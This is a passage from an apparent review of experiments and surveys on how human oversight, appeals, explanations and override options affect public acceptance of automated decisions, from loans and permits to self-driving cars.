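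Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this experiment found an effect because the civil servant made the decision herself with advice from the AI, whereas in most earlier studies the human only supervised the machine. This is plausible, since a civil servant who must decide before the letter goes out clearly has a job to do. If they are right, human approval would increase acceptance when it visibly requires judgment, but merely adding a supervisor might not.

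The two experiments differ in other ways, though. One is about a bank refusing a loan and the other about a city sending a warning. Kim could try another bank, but a property owner can't choose another city government. Participants in the rental experiment also answered detailed questions about the decision-maker before they rated fairness, which may have made them more aware that a civil servant was involved.

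Other evidence on human oversight is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues that found no clear gain in fairness even when a human supervised every decision. But *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) cites a study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach as evidence that more human oversight of automated public decisions can make them seem fairer.

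### Public agencies and companies

Who employs the overseer may matter too. In Waldman and Martin's study, hiring an overseer raised the legitimacy of public agencies' automated decisions, even above that of decisions made by humans alone. The program with an overseer averaged +9 on the scale from −100 to +100, while a separate group who read about the human decisions rated them −9 on average. Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the legitimacy of human decisions by about 15 points and that of automated decisions by about 11. People may prefer a program with a human overseer because they hope each will correct the other's mistakes.

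Similar online surveys about companies produced the opposite result for oversight and a better one for appeals. US participants used the same scale to judge automated decisions ranging from song suggestions in an app to hiring. Compared with only telling people that a computer program had made the decision, offering an appeal to a review board raised legitimacy by 4.5 points, while hiring a professional to oversee the program lowered it by 6.5. In another survey, which also described how the decision turned out, the appeal raised legitimacy by 8.3 points and the overseer made no clear difference.

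The description of the overseer was almost the same for companies and public agencies, so the wording can't easily explain the conflict. Participants may have assumed that a professional employed by a company would protect the company. An applicant can at least start an appeal herself.

In the company surveys, an appeal mainly made decisions seem more legitimate when they went against the person. For bad outcomes, average legitimacy was −4 when the description mentioned no safeguard and 18 when it mentioned an appeal. For good outcomes, the averages were 33 and 36, a difference too small to be clear, presumably because someone who got the job has nothing to appeal. Even with an appeal, bad outcomes seemed less legitimate than good ones. An appeal also did little to make decisions that relied on race seem legitimate, apparently because people don't think it makes up for using an unacceptable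 rule. With a bad outcome, such decisions averaged −44 without an appeal and −33 with one.

### Importance and reversibility

One would expect people to care more about a human check when more is at stake, such as for surgery rather than a parking permit. Waldman and Martin's results for public decisions broadly fit this. In the table, importance is the average rating, from a separate survey, of how critical each decision was in someone's life. The gain is how much legitimacy rose when the agency hired an overseer, compared with only giving notice.

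| What the program decides | Importance | Gain from an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes the city fixes | −8 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| How much money schools receive | about 42 | 8.7 |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | about 42 | 16.8 |
| Which health services a patient receives | 67 | 12.7 |
| Which prisoners get parole | 66 | 19.0 |

The overseer made almost no difference for potholes and a large one for parole. Waldman and Martin had predicted the reverse, that an overseer would help less as decisions became more important. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, because the overseer helped more for police patrols than for health services, which were rated more important.

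Importance and reversibility are hard to separate in this list. A road crew that fixes the wrong pothole can fix the right one next week, but a prisoner wrongly refused parole can't get back the extra year he spent in a cell. People might want a human involved in parole because the decision is important, because mistakes are permanent, or both.

In the loan experiment, participants considered a house loan much more important than a holiday loan, rating the stakes at 1.70 and 0.38 on a scale from −3 to +3. Yet the value they placed on an appeal didn't clearly depend on the loan's purpose, and oversight made no detectable difference for either loan. This is what one would expect if people cared more about whether a decision can be reversed than about how important it is, since a bank can reverse both refusals. But the experiment had only about 11 people per version and could have missed a modest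 difference.

An experiment on medical decisions could test reversibility more directly. Participants would read about software that chooses a patient's treatment. The success rate and side effects would be the same in two versions of the scenario, except that the side effects would stop when the patient stopped the treatment in one version and be permanent in the other. Some participants would read that a doctor must approve the choice, and others that a doctor will review it a week later if the patient asks. If approval were much more popular than later review only when the side effects were permanent, people would be responding to what each arrangement can prevent. If approval were equally popular in both versions, they might simply feel that a doctor should be involved before the decision takes effect.

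### Having a say and controlling the outcome

Psychologists who study procedural justice, the fairness of how decisions are made, distinguish having a say in a decision from controlling its outcome. A tenant who tells a judge why her rent was late has a say, but the judge controls the outcome. People can value having a say because it might change the result, and also for its own sake, because being heard is a sign of respect.

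Waldman and Martin describe influential research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to comply with decisions that go against them if the process was fair and gave them a chance to be heard. They add that other researchers dispute whether the process matters more than the result, at least for court rulings. The company surveys partly support those researchers, since an appeal narrowed the gap between good and bad outcomes without closing it.

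Approval before a decision gives a human control over the outcome, but that human is usually an official or a doctor, and the person affected may gain nothing directly. If a caseworker signs a refusal after reading only the software's summary, the claimant has had no more say than if the software had refused the claim on its own.

| Arrangement | Can the affected person put her case? | Who controls the outcome? |
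|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a claim, with no appeal | No | The software, within rules that people set |
| A caseworker approves the refusal from the file | No | The caseworker |
| A caseworker hears the claimant, then decides | Yes, beforehand | The caseworker |
| Software refuses, and the claimant can appeal to a human | Yes, afterwards | The human reviewer, if she appeals |
| Software recommends surgery, and the patient must consent | Yes, beforehand | The patient can refuse, but can't insist on surgery |

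Haim and Yogev found that the option of a hearing increased support for government algorithms, which is consistent with people valuing a say. The EU experiment's results are also consistent with this. Politicians' approval restored people's acceptance of the budget but not their sense that citizens could be heard, presumably because it gave politicians control without giving citizens a new way to speak.

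Participants in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues gave separate ratings, from −3 to +3, for whether Kim could express views during the process and whether Kim could influence the outcome.

| What participants rated | No appeal | Same system reassesses, with new information | Different human decides, with the old information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim could express views | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
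| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

An appeal raised the rating for having a say by more than a point and the rating for influence by less than half a point, but both stayed below zero. Participants thought an appeal made the process fairer, yet most probably still didn't think Kim had much say or influence. They may have suspected that the bank would read the objection and refuse again.

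Neither question showed a clear difference between the two kinds of appeal. People may still care whether a human or a machine hears an appeal, because the two versions also differed in what Kim could do: Kim could give new information to the machine but not to the human. If the bank had missed that Kim was about to start a better-paid job, Kim could correct this only in the appeal to the machine. No participant read about a human who listens to new arguments, which is probably what most people picture when they imagine an appeal. In their comments, 47 participants wanted people like Kim to be able to discuss the decision with a human.

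One sign that the human reviewer mattered was that participants rated the process as more ethical when a different human would make the new decision than when the same system would reassess the case. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with people wanting a human to take moral responsibility for a refusal even if they don't expect that human to change it.

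Appeals don't always make a process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved people's perceptions of fairness. An appeal that consists of a web form and an automatic reply could plausibly leave people feeling worse than a plain refusal, because they make an effort that no one considers. EU data protection law treats human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest a decision as separate safeguards, and these results suggest it is right to do so.

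### Reasons for a decision

A claimant can't argue effectively against a refusal if she doesn't know the reason for it. Henning and Langenbach, of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, studied how much reasons matter. They recruited 4,250 people who matched the German adult population up to age 69 in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application for a master's programme.

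Participants saw the authority's letter. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters also gave one of five levels of reasons. In the daycare case, for example, the mother learned one of the following:

- only that the authority couldn't offer her a place
- that it allocates places according to "the applicable regulations"
- the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home
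- the criteria, and that the daycare centres she had chosen were full
- the criteria, and that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away

Participants rated how fair the decision and the applicant's treatment were on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all the letters, they rated human decisions about 0.4 points fairer than automated ones. The gap was more than 0.47 points in each group whose letters didn't discuss the applicant's own case. It was 0.17 points when the letter explained what had caused the refusal, and 0.21 when it explained what would have led to a different result.

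Individual reasons improved ratings of human decisions too, but they helped automated decisions more. Without reasons, an automated decision scored 0.58 points lower than a human one. Explaining the cause of the refusal raised the automated decision's score by 1.22 points. Compared with a human decision that came without reasons, an automated decision with individual reasons therefore scored

−0.58 + 1.22 = +0.64 points.

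An agency that wants people to see its decisions as fair might therefore gain more by explaining them properly than by having an official sign unexplained letters. In the experiment, participants were meant to understand that the official had made the decision, not just signed the letter. Even so, replacing the software with a human achieved less than telling applicants what had happened in their own cases.

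With individual reasons, the gap between human and automated decisions shrank to less than 0.1 points for university admission. For daycare places, it was still 0.26 to 0.36 points and statistically significant. The experiment didn't test why, but parents may feel that a person should make decisions about small children.

An agency could also exploit these results. The phrase about "applicable regulations" gave the mother no new information, since she could have assumed that the authority was following its rules. Yet adding a phrase like this raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones. People can evidently find a process fairer without learning anything that would help them challenge it, so higher ratings alone don't show that an explanation is good.

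Henning and Langenbach didn't offer anyone an appeal, but the loan experiment varied both explanations and appeals. With an explanation, Kim learned how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. Participants thought this made Kim better informed, but an appeal improved their ratings of the process by about as much without an explanation as with one. This is surprising, because an explanation should make an appeal much more useful. One possible reason is that participants only read about Kim and never had to write an appeal themselves, so they may not have noticed that Kim would have little to put in one without an explanation.

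People who imagine contesting a decision about their own home seem more aware of the problem. In interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes, Yurrita found that they wanted help understanding an algorithmic decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. A right to appeal provides none of these by itself. If a welfare agency's software counts a woman's wages twice and the agency's letter cites only "the applicable regulations", she can appeal, but she will have to guess what went wrong. If the letter lists the income that the software counted, she can see the mistake and send in two payslips.

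## Stopping or overriding a system while it acts

Supervising a system that proceeds unless a human interrupts it is more demanding than approving its decisions. Someone who approves a decision receives a request and can often take time over it, but someone who can only interrupt has to keep watching while nothing is wrong, notice the fault without being prompted and act before it does harm.

Self-driving cars are the main case because their software adjusts speed and steering many times a second, too often for a passenger to approve each adjustment. Anyone who wants a say in how the car drives during the trip must be able to interrupt it.

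The power to override a system can also cause crashes. Suppose a car moves out to pass a cyclist, and a nervous passenger thinks it is drifting into the next lane and pulls the wheel back toward the cyclist. A human override is useful only if the people using it prevent more harm than they cause.

### Who can intervene in a self-driving car

Several different people could have the power to interrupt, and they can do different things with it.

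| Person | What they can typically do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who can take over | Brake, steer or switch the automation off | May have stopped paying attention |
| Safety operator on board | The same, as a paid job | Costs about as much as an ordinary driver |
| Steward on board | Help passengers and perhaps trigger an emergency stop | May have no way to steer |
| Remote operator | Advise the car, stop it or, in some systems, drive it | Depends on cameras and a data link |
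| Passenger with a stop button | Tell the car to pull over | Can't steer and may not be watching the road |

A survey respondent who wants "a human able to take control" could mean almost any of these arrangements. The difference matters because a taxi company saves a driver's wages only if it can run without a safety operator. Some legislators want to require a safety operator, as a later section explains.

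### The distance a car covers during a takeover

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead and the software fails to detect her. A person who is already driving might react within one second, so the car would travel about 28 metres and stop 12 metres short of her.

Now suppose the software is driving and the person behind the wheel is looking at his phone. He needs three seconds to look up, realise that the car isn't slowing down and press the brake. In that time, the car travels

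13.9 × 3 = 41.7 metres,

so it hits her at full speed before he touches the pedal. The delays are invented, and real ones depend on how attentive the person is and how confusing the situation is. A remote operator who reacted just as slowly, with video that arrived half a second late, would lose another seven metres. At 80 km/h, a three-second delay uses up 67 metres.

An override is much more useful when a self-driving car detects that it has a problem. If the car stops in front of a flooded street and alerts a remote operator, the operator can take a minute to choose another route. Humans are therefore better able to resolve a problem that leaves them time to think than to prevent a sudden crash.

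JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% of 2,898 US vehicle owners surveyed in April 2026 named emergency handling as a concern. Some of them may want an override mainly for sudden emergencies, when it would help least.

### Riders and non-riders

In early 2026, *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) analysed a survey of 8,567 US adults. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this as people who hadn't, even though riders were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. So people don't seem to want an override just because they have a low opinion of the technology.

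However, the question didn't require respondents to accept a higher fare for an override, or the risk that another passenger would grab the wheel. About 72% of riders also said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. Many of them had presumably used robotaxis, whose passengers normally can't take over the driving, so people can evidently want an override and still be willing to ride without one.

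Other surveys find large differences between riders and everyone else. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, and JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) compares robotaxi riders with the general population.

| Survey | What it measured | Riders | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, February 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% of non-riders |
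| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% of non-riders |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% of the general population |

Riding may well reassure people, but we can't tell how much from these gaps, because enthusiasts are more likely to try a robotaxi. In the Pew survey, about 50 of every 1,000 adults had ridden in a driverless car, and about 20 of those 50 were very comfortable with it. Of the roughly 930 who had never ridden in one, about 47 were very comfortable. Very comfortable people who had never ridden outnumbered those who had, so the gap could exist even if no ride had changed anyone's mind.

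National confidence in self-driving vehicles has hardly changed. JD Power's index of comfort with the vehicles and willingness to buy them was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Meanwhile, the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. Learning what the technology is doesn't seem to make people much more comfortable with it.

Living near robotaxis may not be enough to make people accept them either. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo carries passengers. Only 5% had used a driverless service in the previous year, and 9% considered such cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. This contrasts with the large rise in support in San Francisco, but the questions differ, since someone can want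 a city to permit robotaxis and still doubt that they are safe.

Most of these surveys also omit the option most relevant to interruption, a car that drives itself while a human supervises. When YouGov polled 1,002 US adults in August 2025, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if the cost and convenience were equal, and 9% would choose a driverless one. Some of the 78% might have accepted a self-driving taxi with a safety operator behind the wheel.

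### Staff on board and remote operators

One experiment varied the human's position. *An assessment of the willingness to choose a self-driving bus* (Wien, 2019) asked 282 public transport users to imagine a short bus trip to work or a place of study. In this stated-choice experiment, which works much like a conjoint experiment, each person made six choices between a regular bus, a self-driving bus and neither. The fares, travel times and waiting times varied, as did the supervision on the self-driving bus, which had a steward on board, a screen for contacting the bus operator and seeing what the bus detected, or neither a steward nor a screen.

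The steward made the self-driving bus less attractive, with a coefficient of −0.30. An extra euro on the fare had a coefficient of −2.08, so the effect of the steward was equivalent to a fare increase of

0.30 / 2.08 ≈ €0.14.

The screen had no detectable effect. Respondents had reservations about the self-driving bus, since they would have paid about twice as much to shorten a trip on it as to shorten one on the regular bus, but neither form of supervision made them more willing to choose it.

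This conflicts with earlier studies by Piao and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, who asked people directly whether they would ride with or without an employee on board and found that they preferred having one. Wien suggests that passengers may dislike being watched, or may take the employee's presence as a sign that the bus is unreliable. The method could also explain the conflict, because a direct question draws attention to the employee, while someone comparing two buses may care more about saving a euro.

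Wien's result is weak evidence about interruption in particular. The sample was mostly young and highly educated, and the choice screens listed the feature only as "steward". Some respondents may have imagined a ticket inspector rather than someone who could stop the bus.

Passengers on a real self-driving bus in Scotland seemed to value the staff much more. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, in *How autonomous bus trials affect passengers’ views*, surveyed 490 people who had just ridden a full-size bus between Fife and the edge of Edinburgh in 2023. The bus travelled at up to 80 km/h, with a safety driver behind the wheel and a second employee looking after passengers. 95% felt the bus had driven safely, but only 38% would have felt comfortable with no staff on board. Most had taken the bus to try out the technology, so the wider public may well be more reluctant.

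These answers are reasonable, because after a smooth trip a passenger can't easily tell how much was due to the software and how much to the safety driver, who may have corrected a mistake without her noticing. The same problem affects other trials. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Almost 90 percent of automated shuttle bus riders surveyed* (2019), nearly nine in ten riders in a small Berlin study were at most slightly worried about their safety. They were on accompanied test rides, so their answers may not apply to a shuttle with nobody in charge on board.

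The Scottish question also involved removing both employees at once. Some passengers would have missed the safety driver, and others the person who could deal with a drunk passenger or help someone who had fallen. Fonzone and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which women were more satisfied than men with an automated shuttle but more hesitant to ride alone, partly because of concerns about security without staff on board.

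Taxi passengers may be afraid of the employee in the car. Among women in the Los Angeles survey, 21% considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services such as Uber and Lyft. A safety operator could therefore make robotaxi passengers feel safer from crashes but less safe from harassment. InsideEVs reports that 56% of women in areas that Waymo serves worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers. If the other women worried at least as much about drivers as about the technology, adding a safety operator might deter a large minority.

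A German experiment that Fonzone and colleagues describe suggests a way to separate the effects of human company and human control. A person drove a shuttle while hidden from its 65 passengers. The same method would let researchers compare a visible steward who can't intervene, a visible safety operator who can, and no visible staff, while keeping the quality of the driving the same.

There is even less evidence about remote operators. Wien's screen let passengers contact the bus operator, but that is different from having an operator who watches the bus and can stop it. JD Power has expanded its 2026 study of robotaxi riders to include their views of remote operator support. Good ratings would not necessarily mean that riders trust remote operators to prevent crashes, because a rider may be grateful to one just for unlocking a jammed door.

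### Valuing a small amount of control

People may want an override even if it would rarely help them. The best evidence comes from a task unrelated to driving. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could alter its output, even slightly.

Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The first experiment had 288 participants in a university laboratory. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. This rose to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 predictions, and to 76% when they could adjust every prediction by up to ten percentiles.

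The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how large the adjustments could be.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to two percentiles were about as willing to use it as those who could adjust them by up to ten. Yet even if every two-percentile adjustment went in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. Participants received the same 20-cent bonus for any average error between 15 and 20, so if the model performed as described, these adjustments would have earned them nothing extra.

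Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than as much control as possible. This fits the results well, though some participants may have overestimated how much their adjustments would help, and few would have worked out the effect on the bonus. Participants did use the control they had, and those who could adjust the predictions by up to two percentiles changed them by 1.3 on average.

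People may want control over other people's judgments as well as those of machines. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use the predictions of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them. An aversion to algorithms wouldn't explain this result. Perhaps people dislike committing to anyone's judgment when they expect it to contain mistakes they can't correct.

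If this carries over to robotaxis, a button that tells the car to pull over might reassure passengers nearly as much as a steering wheel would. It would also avoid some of the danger of letting a frightened passenger steer. But participants in the prediction task adjusted each prediction before it counted, had no emergency to respond to, and couldn't injure anyone with a mistake. Someone who is happy with a tiny adjustment to a predicted test score might still want a brake pedal when her children are in the car. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 54% had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but 31% did for transporting children.

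In the prediction experiments, participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions overall, because more of them used it instead of relying on their own worse judgment. An override in a car might not have the same benefit. It could persuade more people to use a safer car, but its overall effect on safety would depend on how often they overrode the software when it was right.

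### Having someone to blame

A human who can intervene also gives the public a person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied how people divide blame between a human and a machine that share control of a car. One is the main driver, and the other monitors and should intervene if the main driver makes a mistake.

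Awad and colleagues asked 779 US participants, recruited online, to read about a car that stays in its lane and kills a pedestrian, although it could have swerved and killed no one. In cars with two drivers, the main driver fails to swerve and the second fails to intervene, so both are at fault. Participants rated the human in the car and either the car or its manufacturer from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy they were and how much they had caused the death. The researchers then combined the blame and causation ratings.

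| Who drives, and who can intervene | Human | Car or manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives alone | 76 | 36 |
| Human drives, machine can intervene | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives, human can intervene | 70 | 60 |
| Machine drives alone | 33 | 76 |

The last two rows compare a fully autonomous car with and without a human supervisor. The software makes the same fatal mistake in both, but when there was a supervisor, participants blamed that person more than the machine that was driving. The rating for the car or its manufacturer was 16 points lower with a supervisor than without one, and the rating for the human was 38 points higher.

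A general leniency towards machines can't explain this. When the first driver was steering correctly and the second wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, participants blamed the second heavily whether it was a human or a machine. Shared driving alone can't explain it either. In another study with 786 participants, a machine that drove badly scored 57 when a human failed to correct it, but 68 when a second machine did. Participants also thought the humans and machines were about equally competent, so lower expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

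Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the software nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Press coverage focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a film, but no evidence for this was found. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too forgiving of manufacturers in such cases, leaving them with too little reason to improve their cars.

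The pattern didn't appear in another study of crash dilemmas, where participants blamed humans and machines about equally, so it may be limited to clear mistakes. All of these studies date from around 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. People who use robotaxis regularly might judge the software more or less harshly.

Awad and colleagues measured blame after a death, but didn't ask whether participants would ride in such cars or allow them on the road. Their results show that people blame a human supervisor, but can't show that people want a supervisor for that reason. The drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gives some reason to doubt that they do, since naming accountable officers didn't make the autonomous drone more popular. On present evidence, a wish for some control seems to explain the demand for an override better than a wish for someone to blame.

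The two motives could also conflict in the same person. A pedestrian might like every self-driving car to have a responsible human behind the wheel. If she bought such a car, she would be that human, and she might get most of the blame for a crash she had three seconds to prevent. She might therefore prefer to buy a car with no steering wheel.

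## Whether acceptance follows the stage, the amount of control or accuracy

Someone who wants a pilot to choose a drone's target may care who makes that decision, want people to do as much as possible at every stage, or expect a pilot to kill fewer villagers by mistake. If she cares about the stage, an army that wanted her support would have to have a human at that stage. If she cares about the amount of control, it would have to give humans more to do, and if she cares about accuracy, it would have to use more accurate software.

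Researchers have to change one thing at a time to separate these motives. Suppose a council's software looks for fraud in housing benefit claims, and an official checks each of its decisions.

| Change to the council's system | If people care only about the stage | If they care only about the amount of control | If they care only about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official selects the claims to investigate instead of checking decisions, with the same workload and error rate | Acceptance may rise or fall | No change | No change |
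| The official gets ten minutes for each check instead of two, with the same error rate | No change | Acceptance rises | No change |
| The software makes fewer mistakes, and the official's job stays the same | No change | No change | Acceptance rises |

Few people will care about only one of the three factors (stage, amount of control and accuracy), so the important question is how much each affects acceptance. The motives can also overlap, since someone may want an official involved at a certain stage because she thinks officials prevent the most mistakes there.

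### What people choose from a list

The Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues provide evidence on both the stage of intervention and the amount of control. The researchers asked 1,514 people in 2022 and 1,488 in 2023 how best to make seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, stopping a therapy and releasing prisoners. The table shows the average across all seven.

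| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 18% | 26% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| Don't know | 2% | 1% |

In 2023, two-thirds of answers favoured an arrangement shared between a human and an AI. If people simply wanted as much human control as possible, most would have chosen a human alone. Many respondents may have chosen the shared arrangement because they thought a human and an AI together would make fewer mistakes than either would alone.

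Among the answers that favoured sharing, most gave the decision to the human:

40.6 / (40.6 + 26.1) ≈ 61%.

A human looks at every case in both shared arrangements, but in one she makes the decision and in the other she checks a decision the AI has made. The 61% therefore suggests that people care about the stage at which the human is involved.

The survey doesn't prove that acceptance follows the stage at which humans intervene, because a human who decides also does more than one who checks. Baumann and colleagues treat the four options as steps on a scale of human control, and they call the two in which a human and an AI share the decision "conceptually very similar". They gave respondents no error rates, so some may have expected a human advised by an AI to make fewer mistakes than an AI checked by a human. They also didn't specify when the check happens. A human could check a loan refusal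 before the bank sends it, which is approval, or a week later, which is closer to an appeal.

Acceptance varied widely with the type of decision, as it did in Haim and Yogev's study. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans involved in high-impact decisions such as releasing prisoners or stopping a therapy. About 3% would accept AI that stopped a therapy without human oversight, while around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news.

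The seriousness of a mistake can't fully explain these differences. People found AI more acceptable for diagnosis than for hiring, even though a wrong diagnosis can kill and a wrongly rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted algorithms less for subjective tasks. Respondents may have thought that a diagnosis has a right answer that software could find, but that choosing whom to interview is a matter of judgment. If so, expected accuracy is part of the explanation.

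Between the two surveys, the share wanting a human alone rose by 7.5 percentage points. The share wanting an AI with a checker fell by 3.9 points, while the falls for a human with advice (1.5 points) and AI alone (1.2 points) could be due to chance. A stage effect, with people turning specifically against humans who only check, could explain these changes, but so could a general wish for more human control. For example, 1.2 points could have moved from AI alone to AI with a checker, 5.1 from there to a human with advice, and 6.6 from there to a human alone. Each move is a single step towards more human control, and together they account for all the changes apart from a small fall in "don't know". Hiring was the only decision for which the share wanting an AI with a checker rose, from 17.7% to 20.1%, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

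The change also differed sharply between language regions. The share wanting only humans to decide whether to stop a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups answered the same question about the same decision, so neither the stage nor the system's accuracy can explain why French speakers' views changed so much more. Demand for human control can evidently change a lot while the systems stay the same. Baumann and colleagues suggest that media coverage of AI differed between the regions.

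### Trading human control against accuracy and cost

Human control looks less important when people have to give something up for it. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment on permits with 2,143 UK residents. Participants saw five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas, then five for parking permits, and chose one system from each pair. For half of the participants, the council's parking rules depended on where the applicant lived and left officials little discretion. For the other half, the rules depended on need and caring responsibilities and left officials a lot of discretion.

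An administrator processed the application in every system, but the algorithm made 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decision. The researchers also varied the algorithm's accuracy, the cost of each application, whether an appeal was possible and several other features. The table shows how much each change altered a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Change | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
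|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 (not significant) |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| The highest cost instead of £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

The highest cost was £1,000 for a visa and £100 for parking. These ranges matter, because a hundredfold increase in cost ought to put people off, and an algorithm that is right 99% of the time makes only one mistake for every twenty that an 80% algorithm makes. It's fairer to ask how much accuracy people would trade for human involvement. For visas, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% added 8 percentage points, or 0.8 for each point of accuracy. Having humans make three-quarters of the decision added 4, so it was worth about

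4 / 0.8 = 5 points of accuracy.

Human oversight increased acceptance of a visa system about as much as raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Waldman and Martin's results imply a far larger effect, since hiring a professional overseer raised legitimacy about as much as cutting the error rate by thirty points.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two experiments compared different things. Waldman and Martin compared a program with an overseer to one without. Horvath and colleagues put an administrator in every system, even those where the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so participants were choosing between some human presence and more of it. Participants also had to guess what "50% of the decision" meant, since an administrator could decide half of the applications or judge half of the criteria for each one.

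This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the amount of control, and the effect was small and uneven. For visas, people who preferred dealing with officials in person chose 54% of the systems with the most human involvement and 47% of those with none, while people who preferred apps were indifferent. Horvath and colleagues also report that, when officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred to cap human involvement at 25%. That finding is shaky because, like the three-point effect for the other parking task, it is significant only at the 10% level.

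Expected accuracy could explain part of even this small effect. The accuracy figures described only the algorithm, so participants had to guess how often the humans would be right. If people wanted humans mainly to correct mistakes, human involvement should have helped more when the algorithm was less accurate. Horvath and colleagues predicted this but found little evidence for it. Because the main effect was four points or less, they could easily have missed such a difference.

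A system lost 9 to 12 points when people had no right to appeal, at least twice as many as it gained from any increase in human involvement. For parking permits, the lack of an appeal also lowered fairness ratings by about as much as the gain in accuracy raised them. People therefore seem to value a chance to correct a decision afterwards more than greater human involvement in making it, which fits the results of the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues. This is some of the better evidence that the stage matters, but Horvath and colleagues added or removed the appeal instead of moving a human from one stage to another, and they didn't specify that a human would hear the appeal.

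### How much people care about results

Participants in the two German conjoint studies, on policing and health care, placed a similar value on safeguards before deployment. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022), each participant made ten choices between two algorithms, with the option of choosing neither. The algorithms predicted burglaries in one study and skin cancer in the other. They differed in yearly cost per household, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, who could inspect the system, and the true positive rate, which is the share of actual burglaries or cancers that the algorithm predicts.

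Participants would give up testing by independent experts for a gain of about 4 percentage points in the true positive rate when the rates offered ranged from 5% to 15%. They required a little over 6 points when the rates ranged from 85% to 95%. König and colleagues call such gains small, but that is debatable, and giving up an expert audit for them might be sensible. Going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the number of burglaries that the police can anticipate, and going from 85% to 91% cuts missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9.

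These studies also suggest that people judge an algorithm against the others they are shown rather than by a fixed standard. Participants who saw only algorithms with rates of 5% to 15% were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw rates of 85% to 95%, even though a skin cancer test that misses nine cancers in ten is close to useless. In the first study, König and colleagues told some participants that human experts predict just 2.1% of burglaries, which made no difference either. Participants also had no figures for false alarms, which they would need to judge accuracy because an algorithm that flagged every street in the city would predict every burglary.

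König and colleagues left out the choice between full automation and a human in the loop because full automation would be unrealistic for these uses. Their results therefore concern what humans do before deployment, and don't show that a patient would give up her doctor's approval for a slightly better test.

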